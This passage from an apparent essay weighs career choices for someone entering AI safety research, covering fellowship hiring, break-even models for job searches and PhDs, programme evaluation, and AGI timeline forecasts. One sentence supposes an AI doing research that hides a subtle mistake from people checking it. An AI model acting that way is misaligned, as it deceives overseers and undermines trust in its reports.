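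According to MATS, the strongest evidence about a candidate is that someone the employer trusts has worked with them, which is why fellowships matter so much for getting hired. Academic references count for little because, as one interviewee complained, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some organisations find even three months too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who only does well under close supervision. Others would prefer four-week trials, which would let them try out four or five times as many people.

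The gap between applicants and places is growing. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, the founder of a safety organisation reports that fellowship applications to MATS are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers in the field grows 1.25-fold. If MATS's places also grew 1.25-fold a year, the share of applicants who get offers would fall from 5.7% to 4.0% after one year and 2.7% after two. Mentor applications are growing even faster, at 2.2-fold a year. So plenty of people are willing to mentor, and the shortage must be of good mentors or of permanent jobs for the fellows they train.

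Hiring can be an obstacle even when mentors are available. MATS found that certain large organisations could have absorbed more people but had internal limits on headcount. Frontier companies also fill many of the jobs that involve putting safety methods into products with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. This favours people who have worked as engineers at such a company over people who have done a fellowship, though the engineering route carries the dangers of staying put described earlier.

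The interviewees expect AI tools to make all this harder for beginners. Experienced engineers notice and fix a model's bad program design, while juniors often accept code that someone later has to rewrite. Organisations expect that within two to five years they will need fewer juniors who mainly run other people's experiments and more people who can choose good questions. When a reader asked how well the predictions in its 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked but thought they had been roughly right. The current results are the impressions of 23 people, and MATS calls them a synthesis, not a quantitative study.

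### When it makes sense to try and probably fail

*Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* models this decision for Alice, a software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about 10% of her income to charity. She is considering living on her savings for six months while she applies to existing safety organisations. Her decision depends on five quantities:

- r, the number of applications she can make in a year
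- p, the chance that any one of them leads to an offer
- B, how much more she values a year in the new job than a year in her present one, counting salary, donations and the good she does at work
- c, what a year of searching costs her
- ρ (rho), the rate at which she discounts the future

A benefit of B every year is worth B/ρ as a lump sum today. While Alice searches, she can expect r × p offers a year, so the attempt is worth making if

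r × p × B/ρ > c

Searching is therefore worthwhile only if each application has at least a cρ/(rB) chance of success. Suppose Alice can make 20 applications a year, searching costs $60,000 a year, and she values the new job at $60,000 a year more than her old one. At a discount rate of 20%, switching jobs is worth $300,000 to her, and she breaks even if each application has a 1% chance. If the real chance is 2%, six months of applications give her an 18% chance of a job. She will probably fail, but on average the attempt leaves her about $26,000 better off by her own valuation.

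The model overstates Alice's chances because it treats her applications as independent. If one employer turns her down for lack of research experience, the next probably will too, so ten applications may give her no better chance than four or five independent ones would.

### The best success rate for the field

The field counts different costs and benefits. It doesn't matter to the field whether Alice enjoys her new job. What matters is how much better she does it than the person who would otherwise have got it, and how much good the world loses while she looks for work, such as the donations she stops making. If there are K posts and N applicants, one more applicant of unknown ability has a K/N chance of getting a post. The field gains from that applicant as long as

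(K/N) × (improvement on the runner-up) > cost of a failed attempt

Suppose the improvement is worth $60,000 in total and a failed attempt costs other people $15,000. The best success rate for the field is then 15,000/60,000, or 25%, so 100 posts should attract 400 people. But someone with Alice's costs and preferences breaks even at a success rate of about 10% for a six-month search, so people will keep entering until there are about 1,000. The last 600 together leave the world slightly worse off, even though entering is a reasonable choice for each of them.

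The improvement on the runner-up depends on how much applicants differ. If their abilities follow an exponential distribution, in which people vary but nobody is hundreds of times better than average, those who get posts are on average

1 + ln(N/K)

times as good as the average applicant. With 2,203 applicants and 126 places, that is 3.9 times. But the best of the people who just missed out are nearly as good, and a successful applicant improves on them only by about as much as one average applicant would produce. So about a quarter of what the successful applicant appears to achieve is really due to them. If a few applicants are far better than everyone else, this share is larger. In a distribution where quadrupling the number of applicants doubles the ability of the best one, it is about half, and a large crowd of applicants does more good because it may contain one of these rare people.

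The best number of applicants depends heavily on which distribution is closer to the truth, and nobody has measured that. Even if a few people are vastly better than the rest, the best number for Alice's field in the model is around 11,600, while over 178,000 would choose to enter. The explanation given is that one more application costs Alice only $690 by her own accounting, while it would be best for the field if people stopped applying once the gain from another applicant fell below $18,000. This comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because the $690 is for a single application and the $18,000 is for a whole failed attempt.

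Organisations that encourage people to change careers have an incentive to attract as many applicants as possible, because applications are easy to count and the organisations don't suffer the consequences when those people fail. Without figures on how many people try, how good they are and how much failing harms them, nobody can say whether the encouragement has gone too far. The essay argues that nothing would alert the advisers if the encouragement were doing net harm, though it doesn't claim that this is happening now.

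### A year's attempt for the student

The student with the three offers has far less to lose than Alice. Suppose the student asks the robotics group to hold the PhD place for a year, does the three-month fellowship, and applies for permanent safety posts in the meantime. If no offer comes, the student starts the robotics PhD a year late.

The earlier estimates for training first allow a comparison in years of safety research. Starting the robotics PhD now is worth 25 years, if it makes the student 25% more productive for 25 years and there is an 80% chance of switching afterwards:

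25 × 1.25 × 0.8 = 25

Getting a safety post this year is worth the full 30 years. Failing and starting the PhD a year late is worth 24 × 1.25 × 0.8 = 24 years. So success gains five years and failure loses one, and the attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above

1/(5 + 1) ≈ 17%

If each application has a 3% chance and the student sends 12, the chance of at least one offer is 31%, provided the applications are independent. If they are so similar that they are equivalent to only six independent ones, the chance is 17% and the student breaks even. A good reference from the fellowship's mentor should raise the 3% chance, although nobody has published figures for how much.

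The calculation changes if the university won't hold the place. Suppose the student then has an even chance of getting an equally good place the following year, and otherwise takes an industry job worth only ten years of safety work. Failure is worth 0.5 × 24 + 0.5 × 10 = 17 years, a loss of eight. The attempt is then worthwhile only with at least a 62% chance of success, which hardly anyone entering this market has. The student should therefore get the university's agreement in writing before accepting the fellowship.

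Money matters less. A fellowship that ends in December leaves about nine months before the PhD starts, which would cost $22,500 at $2,500 a month. A six-month extension on MATS's terms would pay about $46,000 during that time. An extension also gives the mentor more time to see whether the student can work independently.

If the university is holding a place for the student in the safety PhD, the fellowship adds little by this measure, since the student would do safety research either way. It could still provide contacts, or show the student after three months, rather than three years into the PhD, that they dislike the work.

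### Objections to the model

One reader of the essay donates to animal charities but would be better suited to a job in AI safety. Alice's decision is simple because her donations and her work serve the same cause, while this reader would be giving up one cause for another. A student who doesn't donate to charity wouldn't have this problem. The author accepted that putting everything in dollars hides a personal judgement about what matters, and that someone using different values could reach the opposite answer.

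Another reader found the mathematics hard to follow and noticed that the online calculator gave the same results whatever numbers they entered. The author admitted this was probably a bug and called the essay a draft. The formulas don't depend on the calculator, but its results aren't a reliable basis for a career decision.

A larger weakness is the model's assumption that employers can see exactly how good each applicant is. MATS's figures suggest that they judge this poorly. If employers often pick the wrong person, having more applicants improves their choices less than the model predicts, and the best number of applicants is smaller. But these errors also give people who just missed out a better reason to apply again.

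Displacement matters less for a student than for Alice. If only a quarter of what a safety researcher achieves is additional, that fraction is the same whether the student gets the post now or after a PhD. Every figure in the student's calculation therefore shrinks by the same proportion, and the break-even chance stays at 17%. Alice's donations don't shrink, so adjusting for displacement can reverse the answer for her. The author also thinks the gamble is more favourable early in a career, and advises people in mid-career to apply for a few jobs before leaving their current one. People can also apply for a career-transition grant, because a refusal from a major funder is a warning that takes little effort to get.

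The model covers only people who apply to existing organisations. Someone who founds a new one, or brings money or a supervisor into the field, adds places instead of competing for them.

### Adding places as well as applicants

Soon after starting Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, its founder wrote about the shortage of places in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, saying that many great people were failing to get even into the programmes meant to bring people into the field. Apollo is now one of the organisations that supply mentors to MATS. Most new graduates can't start an organisation, but they can do other kinds of field-building, meaning work that enlarges or improves a research field.

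A simple way to estimate what such work adds is

researchers added = n × c × q

Here n is the number of people who go into safety research after contact with the student's project, c is the share of them who would not have done so otherwise, and q is how much each of those people adds compared with an average researcher, after allowing for anyone they displace. The values in the table are invented to show how the terms differ.

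| Activity | What it mainly adds | n | c | q | Researchers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a student safety group for five years | Applicants | 4 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Helping to teach a university course on safety | Better-prepared applicants | 2 | 30% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Becoming a professor of AI safety | PhD places and a mentor | 10 | 50% | 0.8 | 4 |
| Bringing safety questions into a robotics department | Part of the time of people who already have posts | 2 | 90% | 0.3 | 0.5 |

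A student group is the easiest to start. The student running it invites speakers, holds a weekly reading group, and helps members find a first project. At half a day a week, this takes up about half a year of research time over a five-year PhD. If the group produces half an extra researcher on average, and a research career lasts 25 years, it adds 12.5 years of work. That makes the group well worth the student's time if these estimates are anywhere near right.

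But the group also persuades some people to try who then fail. Suppose there are 16 of them. If each spends 22 hours on an application, together they lose about two months of work. If each gives up half a year to search for a job, they lose eight years, which is most of what the group achieved. An organiser can avoid nearly all of this loss by advising members to apply while still studying and to keep another option open. The organiser can also tell them how low the acceptance rates are.

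Teaching reaches more people, but most of them took the course for other reasons, and those who go into safety may well have been interested already. Its best effect may be on students who later work elsewhere in machine learning. The formula leaves them out because nobody has a good way to count them.

Becoming a professor adds the most because the field lacks supervisors. Someone who supervises 20 doctoral students over a career, half of whom stay in safety, trains ten researchers. Most people with PhDs never become professors, so with a 10% chance of becoming one, the expected result falls from four researchers to 0.4. A student who hopes to take this route needs a strong publication record and a department willing to hire in safety. A well-known robotics group could help with the publication record, and with finding such a department if the student keeps publishing on safety.

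The robotics department is the least obvious choice. Its members already have salaries, computers and supervisors, so someone who spends a third of their time on a safety question takes no scarce place from anyone, and almost certainly wouldn't have done that work otherwise. The student could persuade one labmate to study how a learned reward goes wrong, or find an outside safety researcher to co-supervise a master's thesis. Quality is hard to ensure because few robotics supervisors can judge whether a safety question is worth asking. Critch's complaint also applies here, since a department adds no safety research by relabeling its ordinary work on grippers.

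Students can also help rejected applicants with little effort. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* collects rejection letters and provides two templates that point people towards other programmes and ways to improve. A student group could give its own members similar advice, since they might otherwise take one rejection from a noisy selection process as a final judgement.

### What evaluations can and can't confirm

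Programme evaluations provide some evidence about n. MATS had trained 446 fellows when it advertised for summer 2026, so if 80% of its alumni work in AI safety, n is about 350. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted roughly 600 full-time technical safety researchers, so 350 is large by comparison, even allowing for alumni who work in governance.

Almost nothing is known about c, the share who would not have come anyway. Clay calls this the question programme leaders most want answered and asks readers how to approach it. A grantmaker commented that fellowships are puzzling to evaluate. Pivotal lists employers and universities that its 129 alumni have joined, including the UK AI Security Institute and DeepMind, but the list can't show who would have got there without the programme.

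The cost of an extra researcher depends heavily on how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. The summer stipend and computing budget at MATS come to $27,000 a fellow, excluding housing, staff and mentors' time. If 80% of fellows end up in the field, that is about $34,000 for each one who does. Each additional researcher then costs about $68,000 if half of those would have come anyway, and about $340,000 if nine in ten would have. Even $340,000 may be worth paying, but the programme would then be much less of a bargain than it appears from its alumni figures.

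MATS could estimate c from its waiting list. The 63 people on it in summer 2026 were good enough for a mentor to rank, so they resemble the last fellows chosen. Suppose 80% of those fellows work in safety in two years, compared with 50% of the people who never got off the list. The programme would then account for 30 of the 80 percentage points, and c would be about 38%. The comparison would be imperfect because mentors did prefer the fellows, but it would be far better than asking alumni how much they think the programme affected their careers.

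In a 2025 MATS survey with 123 respondents, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the whole field can do. A stronger CV or reference partly helps one person get a job that someone else would have filled, though it also helps an employer choose well. The survey is otherwise hard to use, because people volunteered to answer it and the share of respondents working at AI safety organisations is 83–100% in each cohort in its table but 50–80% or more in its text.

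### Whether growth lowers quality or feeds capabilities teams

Some people think the programmes are growing at the expense of quality. One critic claimed in an online discussion that the typical MATS participant had got worse over several cohorts, and that by the end half of them couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk. A MATS organiser said the figure of half was wrong, and pointed to rising mentor ratings and a falling acceptance rate. The critic replied that a low acceptance rate proves little, because as places become more valuable, more people learn to look good on the application.

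The later analysis of mentor ratings doesn't fully support either side. Across four successive cohorts, mentors gave fellows an average of 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10 and rated around 25–35% of them highly, so quality didn't collapse or clearly improve. However, the ratings mostly reflect one overall impression, and mentors may change their standards from cohort to cohort.

The two sides may be describing different qualities. The organiser agreed that many mentors now care mainly about how well fellows run experiments, and less about their views on AI strategy. These mentors' ratings could stay the same even if fellows' understanding of the risk declined. Another mentor in the discussion thought most recent projects were fairly shallow because fellows had to produce something employers can recognise within three months. This mentor had started choosing fellows who would be happy to spend the whole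 programme thinking. A PhD is longer and allows more time for thinking, whatever its other disadvantages.

The other worry is that safety programmes supply staff to the teams that make AI more capable. Clay estimated that 4.5% of the fellows, or around 30 people, worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. It is unknown how many of them do capabilities work, since these jobs also include policy and operations. In its 2024 evaluation, MATS listed three alumni who said they worked on capabilities. Two were on Anthropic's team for pre-training, the main stage of training a large model, and one described the job as a mix of alignment and pre-training. The third worked at a start-up incubator on companies meant to improve safety.

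Far more alumni stay in safety than work on capabilities. On the earlier estimates, a year of average work moves safety research forward by 11 hours and capabilities by 29 minutes. Out of 100 alumni, the 80 in safety would add 880 hours a year, while the 4.5 in capabilities would bring AGI forward by about two hours, or about 22 if each contributed ten times the average. Even if nine in ten of the safety researchers would have entered the field anyway, the rest would add 88 hours. That would outweigh the 22 hours of acceleration unless an hour of acceleration does at least four times as much harm as an hour of safety progress does good. The estimate doesn't count safety research that makes products easier to sell, which critics of company safety teams consider the larger problem.

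The share could rise, because Anthropic's fellowship now covers more than safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems, as well as AI safety, AI security, and economics and policy. Reinforcement learning can serve safety or capabilities, but making large models train or run more efficiently is close to what Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours survey calls bottleneck work. A robot-learning student would be a natural candidate for the reinforcement learning track, but should ask what its last few fellows worked on before assuming it involves safety research.

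## How the time left changes the value of training first

A student who starts a five-year PhD in autumn 2027 will finish in 2032. The training helps with AI risk only if one person's research can still make a difference then. Some forecasters now expect AI to be able to take over AI research before the end of the student's first term, while others expect nothing comparable for decades. Nobody will settle that disagreement before the student has to decide, but the student can work out how much better at research the training would have to make them, under each forecast, to justify the time it takes.

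### A break-even rule

Let "arrival" mean the point after which the student's research can no longer affect how things turn out. Suppose the chance of arrival is the same every year until it happens, and there is a 50% chance it happens within m years. Then the chance that it hasn't happened after t years is 2^(−t/m). If m is 10, that chance is 50% after ten years and 25% after twenty.

With a constant yearly chance, the expected time left is always the same, however long people have already waited. So someone who trains for s years, and finishes before arrival, can expect as many working years as someone who started safety research at once. The only cost of training is the risk that arrival comes first. To make up for that risk, training has to multiply the student's later output by at least

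k = 2^(s/m)

For a five-year PhD, k is about 3.2 if the median is 3 years, 1.4 if it is 10 and 1.2 if it is 24.

The student may also do some useful safety work while training, at a fraction a of the rate they would have managed in a safety job. As a share of what they would have achieved by starting at once, the years of training then contribute a × (1 − 2^(−s/m)) and the years afterwards contribute k × 2^(−s/m). Setting the sum to 1 gives

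k = a + (1 − a) × 2^(s/m)

The table assumes that a robotics student could spend one day a week on safety, and that a safety PhD student would produce half as much as someone in a safety job.

| Median time to arrival | Chance that arrival comes after the PhD | k with no safety work during the PhD | k for robotics with a day a week on safety | k for a safety PhD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 31% | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
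| 10 years | 71% | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 24 years | 87% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Shorter training is much easier to justify. Even with a median of three years left, a three-month fellowship only has to make the student 6% more productive to be worthwhile, and a one-year course 26%.

The rule assumes that careers never end, which matters when arrival is far off. If the student would retire after 30 years, k at a median of 24 years rises from 1.2 to 1.3. If training makes someone 25% more productive, as in the earlier example, a robotics PhD with no safety work on the side breaks even at a median of about 45 years once retirement is included. The break-even median falls to about 22 years if the student spends a day a week on safety, and it is about ten years for a safety PhD.

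The rule also assumes that the student will move into safety. If the chance of that is only 80%, k must be divided by 0.8, which raises a k of 1.4 to about 1.8.

Some people expect safety work to matter most just before arrival, when researchers can study nearly finished systems. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, this doesn't change k, because nobody knows which year will be the last, and a student who is still training when it comes will miss it. The timing makes a large difference to someone who is confident about the date. If arrival were certain to come in ten years and only the final year's work mattered, spending five years on a PhD first would not reduce the value of the student's safety work.

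### What the forecasts are about

No forecaster predicts arrival in this sense. They predict milestones, and the definitions differ enough to change the answer.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the *AI 2027* scenario, defines three levels of AI capability. An automated coder is an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that the company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A "top-expert-dominating" AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, estimated a 60% chance that an automated coder would exist by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. He thought the 70% and nearly 90% from the group's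 model were too confident.

Three months later the group published much shorter forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100, and 2050 as the median date if it does. In late July, the median date for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was October 2032. To meet the Metaculus definition, a system must also pass a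 physical test, assembling a model car.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date or chance | k for a five-year PhD with no safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Halstead), August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 | 3.9 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | 7 to 100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including a robotics test | October 2032 | 1.8 |
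| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 | 1.2 |

The last column treats each milestone as the point when a student can no longer influence events. That is too pessimistic for the automated coder, since human safety researchers could still do a great deal after AI takes over the programming. It is probably too optimistic for the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone, because an AI that was superhuman at AI research but mediocre at law wouldn't meet that milestone, yet could already put events beyond a student's influence.

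Both AI Futures forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A student who expects governments or companies to slow it down should use later dates. With the earliest dates, it hardly matters whether a PhD would have to make the student 7 or 100 times as productive as a job would, because few PhDs make even a sevenfold difference.

### How solid the 2027 forecasts are

The AI Futures Project has changed its mind often. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group judged that AI was advancing at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. By November it thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of that scenario.

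METR's study of Anthropic prompted the change. The Indian Express reports that scores on Anthropic's index of its models' capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, which alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Under Kokotajlo's own model, the most aggressive in the group, an AI-driven speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

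Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated in several ways. They projected a superhuman AI researcher in the second half of 2027 from the recent growth in AI's research judgement, and in mid-2028 from employees' reports of their own productivity. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic and several on the same estimate by METR. METR warns that much of the evidence that it saw and Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation. Lifland and colleagues say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, but doubt these would change the main conclusion.

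In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how companies' own staff use AI. On real work at Google, AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. For OpenAI the figure is about 16 minutes, after Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Todd had used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam also found that the length of tasks AI could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than such forecasts predict.

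Naam and METR can both be right. An assistant that often fails at an hour's work can still speed up a researcher who notices the failures and asks again. METR found that most of Anthropic's acceleration came from this kind of assistance, so Naam's figures are stronger evidence against fully automated research in 2027 than against faster progress. But Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, less of the acceleration is self-reinforcing than Lifland and colleagues assume.

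In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the older models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Todd's three scenarios

A student can follow Todd's advice without choosing between these forecasts. In the May interview with 80,000 Hours, he described a short scenario in which companies automate AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030. In the medium scenario, bottlenecks and slower growth in computing power delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the long scenario, the current approach stops producing gains or becomes too expensive, and AI progress stalls for perhaps several decades.

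People who want to plan for the short scenario argue that it is the most dangerous, because the world would be least prepared, so each person's work would matter more. They add that they can still change plans if it doesn't happen. Todd replies that most people, especially students, can't do much in the short scenario. A student who has just started college might not have graduated by 2029. Someone who has spent ten years rising through government might have 10 or 100 times the influence of a new graduate. The graduate may therefore do more good by preparing for the medium scenario, even at the risk of being too late.

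Todd combines the two arguments by noting that a person's ability to help rises over time, while the leverage of AI work falls as more people take it up. The best year to aim for is the one in which ability stops growing faster, in percentage terms, than leverage falls. He thinks that for most people this point comes somewhat later than the shortest forecast. The main question in *Your Biggest Lever*, another interview with Todd, from The Cognitive Revolution, is when your own impact will peak, regardless of when AGI arrives.

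A worked example shows how much depends on leverage. Suppose the student gives a 50% chance to arrival in three years, 25% to arrival in seven, and 25% to no arrival before they retire in 30. Starting safety work now gives an expected

0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.25 × 30 = 10.75 years

of work. After a five-year PhD with no safety work, it is

0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 25 = 6.75 years

The training has to make the student 1.6 times as productive. This is surprisingly little given the even chance that they will be too late, and it is because the long scenario contains most of the working years. If a year of work in the short scenario is worth five ordinary years because so few people are ready, the training has to make them 2.5 times as productive.

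Todd's factor of 10 to 100 would easily exceed either threshold, but it applies to a senior official, not someone with a new doctorate. A PhD is one step towards that kind of influence, and the student would need more years after it. His argument supports building up a career in general much better than it supports doing so through a PhD.

### Advice to skip the PhD, and to start one

By the end of November, 80,000 Hours was publishing more urgent advice. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez asks people who have spent years building career capital to move into AI safety now. She thinks the world could reach a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, so 2027 may be the last year anyone but the top executives of AI companies can make a difference. She concedes there may be more time. The 18 months would end during the first year of the student's PhD.

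Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic researcher who did early work on the diffusion method behind many image generators, spoke to young scientists at Stanford in June. Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026) reports that he thinks AGI may come within three years, and that if it does, the usual path from PhD to postdoc to tenure is no longer the safe choice. The computing power used to train the largest models had grown about ten-million-fold in a decade. Two years of a researcher's work may soon be worth less than one prompt to a new model. He advised choosing problems that get easier to study as models improve, and listed interpretability, safety and AI policy among the fields worth entering. He didn't tell everyone to avoid doctorates, and a safety PhD could follow most of this advice.

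In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, Isola (2026), who supervises doctoral students at MIT, defends starting a PhD. He says the frontier of knowledge will move during the five years of a PhD, but students are free to move with it. He expects human expertise to matter for a long time, partly because people will want someone to understand each part of a system they can't simply trust. He also expects becoming an expert to take as many hours as it always has, so he doesn't think AI makes it pointless to begin.

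Isola, writing for AI students in general, tells those who fear that next year's models will outdo their work that building those models may require it. This is encouraging for a student worried about catastrophe who is writing a safety thesis, but if the thesis is about training large models more cheaply, it means the work may help produce the models the student fears. A student tied to a robotics grant would also have less freedom to change direction than Isola describes.

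In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it depends on having more time than that, or if it assumes 2027 is decisive and has no fallback. A robotics PhD with no safety work until 2032 has the first problem. Giving up every PhD place to live on savings during a year of job applications may have the second. A safety PhD whose first project could be useful within a year avoids both problems, as does a fellowship followed by a PhD place that the university has agreed to hold.

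Deferring the PhD place for a year also lets the student see, by autumn 2028, whether the forecasts for 2027 came true. If they didn't, the PhD will look better than it does now, and the student will have started only a year late. Someone who has already started can get some of the same benefit by leaving if the evidence for short timelines grows stronger.

### Skills that AI may take over

Training can also lose value before arrival if AI becomes able to do what the student spent five years learning. Anthropic said in September that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. According to The Indian Express, staff with access to the best internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

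That last figure should be read with caution. If researchers really achieved 12 times as much, it would be odd for progress only to double, unless they spend most of their time waiting for computers or other people. The replies came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without AI. An earlier METR study, which the AI Futures Project cites, measured speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought that was too low, because people who found AI most useful were less likely to take part.

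Writing code and running standard experiments are the skills most exposed to automation, and they make up much of what an empirical PhD student practises. Suppose a PhD makes the student 25% more productive, but half of that gain comes from programming skill that AI assistants give everyone by 2032. The remaining gain is about 12%, which is below the break-even for a PhD with no safety work, even if the median estimate of the time left is 24 years.

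Research taste, which robotics and doctoral training are supposed to teach, seems safer but may not remain a human speciality until 2032. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggesting that Claude Opus 5 matches expert humans at judging which research ideas will work. Those tasks had checkable answers, but many safety questions don't yet, such as whether a test for deception would still work on a system far more capable than today's. AI may therefore take longer to match people at choosing safety questions.

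Skill at checking AI's work may become more valuable for a while. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish, the Anthropic cofounder, as saying METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Halstead thinks that getting models to reason honestly and pursue the right goals could become the main obstacle to automating programming. Companies as well as safety organisations would then want people who can tell when an AI doing research has made a subtle mistake or is hiding one. A student can practise this in any PhD by checking an agent's experiments instead of accepting its summary. Sohl-Dickstein, who gives similar advice, uses Claude every day for code, graphs and finding errors, but he won't let it write first drafts because he thinks that delegating the writing also means delegating the thinking.

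### Junior jobs

Automating part of a job can increase the number of people who do it. Qureshi's summary of the interview includes two of Todd's examples. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time on tasks AI can do, and their employment in the United States has risen. Cash machines halved the staff a bank branch needed, but banks opened so many more branches that the number of tellers grew for 20 years. It fell only when customers could bank by phone. Automation could also increase the number of safety researchers, because they have far more worth testing than they can test now.

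That growth may not reach beginners. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The study covers the whole economy, and other changes may have contributed to the gap. But the finding fits what safety employers told MATS about expecting to need fewer juniors who mainly run other people's experiments. A PhD keeps the student out of that market for five years, which could either protect them or mean that the junior posts have gone by the time they finish.

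### Why robots slow automation down

Robotics research should be slower to automate, because someone or something has to run the robot. Suppose a student spends 40 hours writing code and then tests two controllers 100 times each, at five minutes a run. The tests take about 17 hours, which brings the experiment to about 57. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the experiment still takes about 21 hours, so the student works less than three times as fast. A project done entirely in simulation would speed up much more. Cheaper robots running in parallel would shorten the tests, but someone would have to buy and repair them.

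Todd lists complex physical skills among those that will hold their value, along with social skills and judgement in messy situations, though he expects robots to take over the physical work eventually. He also warns that it would be an overreaction for a student who could do well in an office job to become a plumber, because office work still pays so much more that plumbing could take a long time to overtake it.

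AI will probably take longest to replace the hardware skills taught in a robotics degree, but few safety teams need them. It is taking over programming and experiments first, and those are the skills that carry over best to safety work. Skill in evaluation is the main exception, since Naam's figures suggest that AI agents still make plenty of mistakes for people to find. Hardware skills are also reasonable insurance for the student's income if AI disrupts other technical jobs, though this is separate from reducing AI risk.
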